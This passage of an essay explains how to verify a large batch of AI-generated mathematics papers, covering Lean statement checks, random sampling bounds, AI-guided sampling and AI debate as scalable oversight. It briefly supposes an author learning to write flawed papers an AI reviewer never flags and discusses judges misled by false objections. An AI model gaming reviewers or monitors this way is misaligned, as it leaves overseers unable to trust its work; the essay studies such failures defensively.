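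People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Buzzard illustrates this with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The lines state that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The theorem covers only positive whole numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false.

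People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally describes objects that can't exist, any claim about all such objects is automatically true, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it.

A formal proof can also be correct but prove something other than the paper's main theorem. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state that theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the conjecture had been formally proved.

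The amount that people need to read varies enormously:

| Theorem | Lean code needed to understand the statement |
|---|---|
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 9 lines, using a definition from Lean's standard library |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library |

In the first case, people can check the statement instead of reading a 199-page paper. An earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, had a similar advantage. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes 249 pages with ten results, each with a formal proof that a computer can recheck. For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem,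 since a wrong definition could easily have made it false.

Somebody also has to run the check independently. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could confirm that Lean accepted the code only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also calls for checking that a project compiles and that Lean is really checking the proof. Lean has had at least one bug that could have let it accept an invalid proof. Buzzard has no reason to expect the OpenAI papers to fail the remaining tests, but nobody had run them systematically when he wrote in November.

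The biggest remaining selection problem is which papers get formalized. Formalization is rapidly getting faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 and could do the same work in 30 hours by November. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. Outsiders could therefore formalize the papers that OpenAI left out. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that formalizing everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage. An attempt may also fail because the proof is wrong or because Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions, so people would still need to examine the papers that could not be formalized.

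### Drawing papers by lottery

A lottery can estimate how many of those papers are wrong without anybody reading them all. Suppose experts draw 60 papers at random and find no serious errors. If 5% of all the papers had serious errors, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The experts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. The general limit after *n* clean draws is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*:

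| Randomly drawn papers, none with a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These limits are slightly too high for a collection of only 722 papers, because each clean paper also leaves fewer that could be wrong. All the randomness comes from the lottery, so errors in different papers don't need to be independent. The calculation still holds if one mistaken result invalidates several papers.

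Even if the experts found no serious errors in the sample of 60, about 30 of the 722 papers could still be seriously flawed. If they found one serious error, the upper limit on the share of flawed papers would rise from about 5% to about 8%. The experts might also miss errors. If they catch 70% of the serious ones, a clean sample supports a limit of about 7%.

The experts also can't swap out a paper for being hard to read. Suppose they give up on three of the 60 and find the other 57 correct. If they count the three as wrong, the upper limit is about 12%. If they replace the three with papers they can read, and find those correct too, the limit returns to about 5% but applies only to papers they can understand. Replacing the unintelligible paper that Lee's colleague gave up on would have reintroduced the selection that the lottery was meant to remove.

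For any of the 722 papers with a complete Lean proof, experts can check just the statement. The 60 full readings could then all come from the roughly 400 papers without Lean code.

### Letting a model guide the lottery

An AI reviewer could read all 400 papers and predict which are wrong. Its predictions may be biased, so averaging them wouldn't give a reliable error rate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, corrects the average using a random sample:

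estimated error rate = average prediction for all papers + average of (expert verdict − prediction) for the sampled papers.

An expert's verdict is 1 if a paper has a serious error and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the AI predicts an average 8% chance of a serious error across all 400 papers. On 60 randomly drawn papers, its predictions average 9%, while experts find serious errors in 6%. The AI was 3 percentage points too high on the sample, so subtracting 3 points from 8% gives an estimate of 5% for the whole collection. This estimate is unbiased even if the AI is a poor reviewer, because the random sample measures its average mistake. Better predictions make the estimate more precise because they are closer to the verdicts.

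*Active Statistical Inference*, by Zrnic and Candès (2024), also lets the model influence which papers the experts read. Papers with less certain predictions are more likely to be selected, and each gap between verdict and prediction is weighted by 1/propensity, where the propensity is the paper's chance of selection. The formula is the doubly robust estimator used for film ratings, with the important advantage that the propensities are always correct, because the experts set them.

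Suppose the AI flags 40 of the 400 papers. Serious errors appear in 20 of the flagged papers and 4 of the other 360, so the true error rate is 6%. The AI predicts a 50% chance of error for each flagged paper and about 1% for each unflagged paper. In the guided version, the experts select each flagged paper with probability 1/2 and each unflagged paper with probability 1/9, so they read 60 papers on average.

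| Method | Standard error with 60 readings | Readings needed for a standard error of 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, verdicts only | 2.8 points | 140 |
| Random sample, with AI predictions | 2.2 points | 100 |
| AI-guided sample, with AI predictions | 1.6 points | 60 |

As with the tax audits, a bad guide can't bias the average estimate, but it can waste readings. Suppose the author learned to write flawed papers that the AI reviewer never flags, so that all 24 errors are among the papers with a one-in-nine chance of being read. The experts would then have about a 6% chance of finding none of them, compared with 2% for a plain random sample of 60. Giving every paper a minimum chance of being read limits this damage. The experts also have to set the chances before the draw and then read every paper selected.

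In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2025), Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues tested a version of this approach on text. Language models labeled texts for politeness, stance and bias, and their stated confidence helped decide which texts people should label. The method needed over 25% fewer human labels in each task for equally good estimates. Refereeing a proof is far harder than labeling a short text, so the saving for mathematics might be quite different. It would depend on how well an AI reviewer's stated confidence predicts which papers it will misjudge.

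### A rival that chooses the step

Random checks can estimate how many papers are wrong, but they are a slow way to find the mistake in a particular paper. If one step in a 100-step proof is flawed, checking a random step finds it 1% of the time, and checking ten different steps finds it 10% of the time. A rival AI could read the whole proof and point to the step it considers wrong, leaving a person to judge only that step. An able rival will find the flaw, but a rival with the same blind spot as the author will miss it, and so will five more copies of that rival.

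Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a general version in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and training rewards whichever one persuades a human judge. If one system gives a long proof, its rival could first say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on until a single step is left. This takes at most seven rounds for a proof with 100 steps and 20 for one with a million. Because the rival chooses the half each time, the system that wrote the proof can't choose which step gets checked.

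Their main theoretical result concerns a judge who can do only a feasible amount of checking, meaning work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Without a debate, such a judge can verify answers in the class NP, which have proofs short enough to read in full. If debaters find the best possible arguments and the judge rules correctly on the final point, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and also covers questions such as who can force a win in many board games.

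The assumption about the judge is more demanding than it looks. Suppose a judge would wrongly reject 1% of valid steps. The judge will then be wrong 1% of the time on steps picked at random from a sound 100-step proof. But a hostile rival can search the proof for a step the judge would wrongly reject. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that the proof contains at least one such step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Letting the rival choose the step helps find flaws, but it also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. One remedy is to have Lean check the disputed step, if somebody can formalize it.

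Optimal debaters are also unrealistic. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which an honest debater knows that a long argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. Their protocols apply when the honest debater can carry out the whole reasoning process step by step. They don't cover cases where the honest debater recognizes a false conclusion but has no feasible step-by-step argument against it.

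The same researchers addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to challenge those probabilities, so the estimator can express doubt without locating the error. The honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the result for the main claim. Many proofs probably violate this condition. If a proof has 100 essential steps and errors in them are independent, lowering the probability that each step is right from 100% to 99% lowers the probability that all are right to 37%.

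Experiments support debate in some settings, but the tasks they tested are very different from research mathematics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. People who saw two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than people advised by a single system. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined oversight of systems much stronger than their overseers. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, oversight succeeded in about 52% of debates and in no more than 14% of cases in the three other games tested.

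Brown and colleagues found that AI judges can reverse correct verdicts when shown a false note that an expert reached the opposite one. A rival in a debate could make equally confident false objections. A judge should therefore see the disputed step and the reasons for the objection, but no claim about who else agrees with it.

Random checks can measure what a rival misses, which debate alone can't reveal. Suppose a rival examines the 400 papers without Lean code and raises no valid objection to 300 of them. Experts could pick 60 of those 300 at random and read them without seeing the rival's comments. If they found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 300 were seriously wrong, provided they would have recognized the errors. If they found several, they would see which kinds of mistake the rival had missed.
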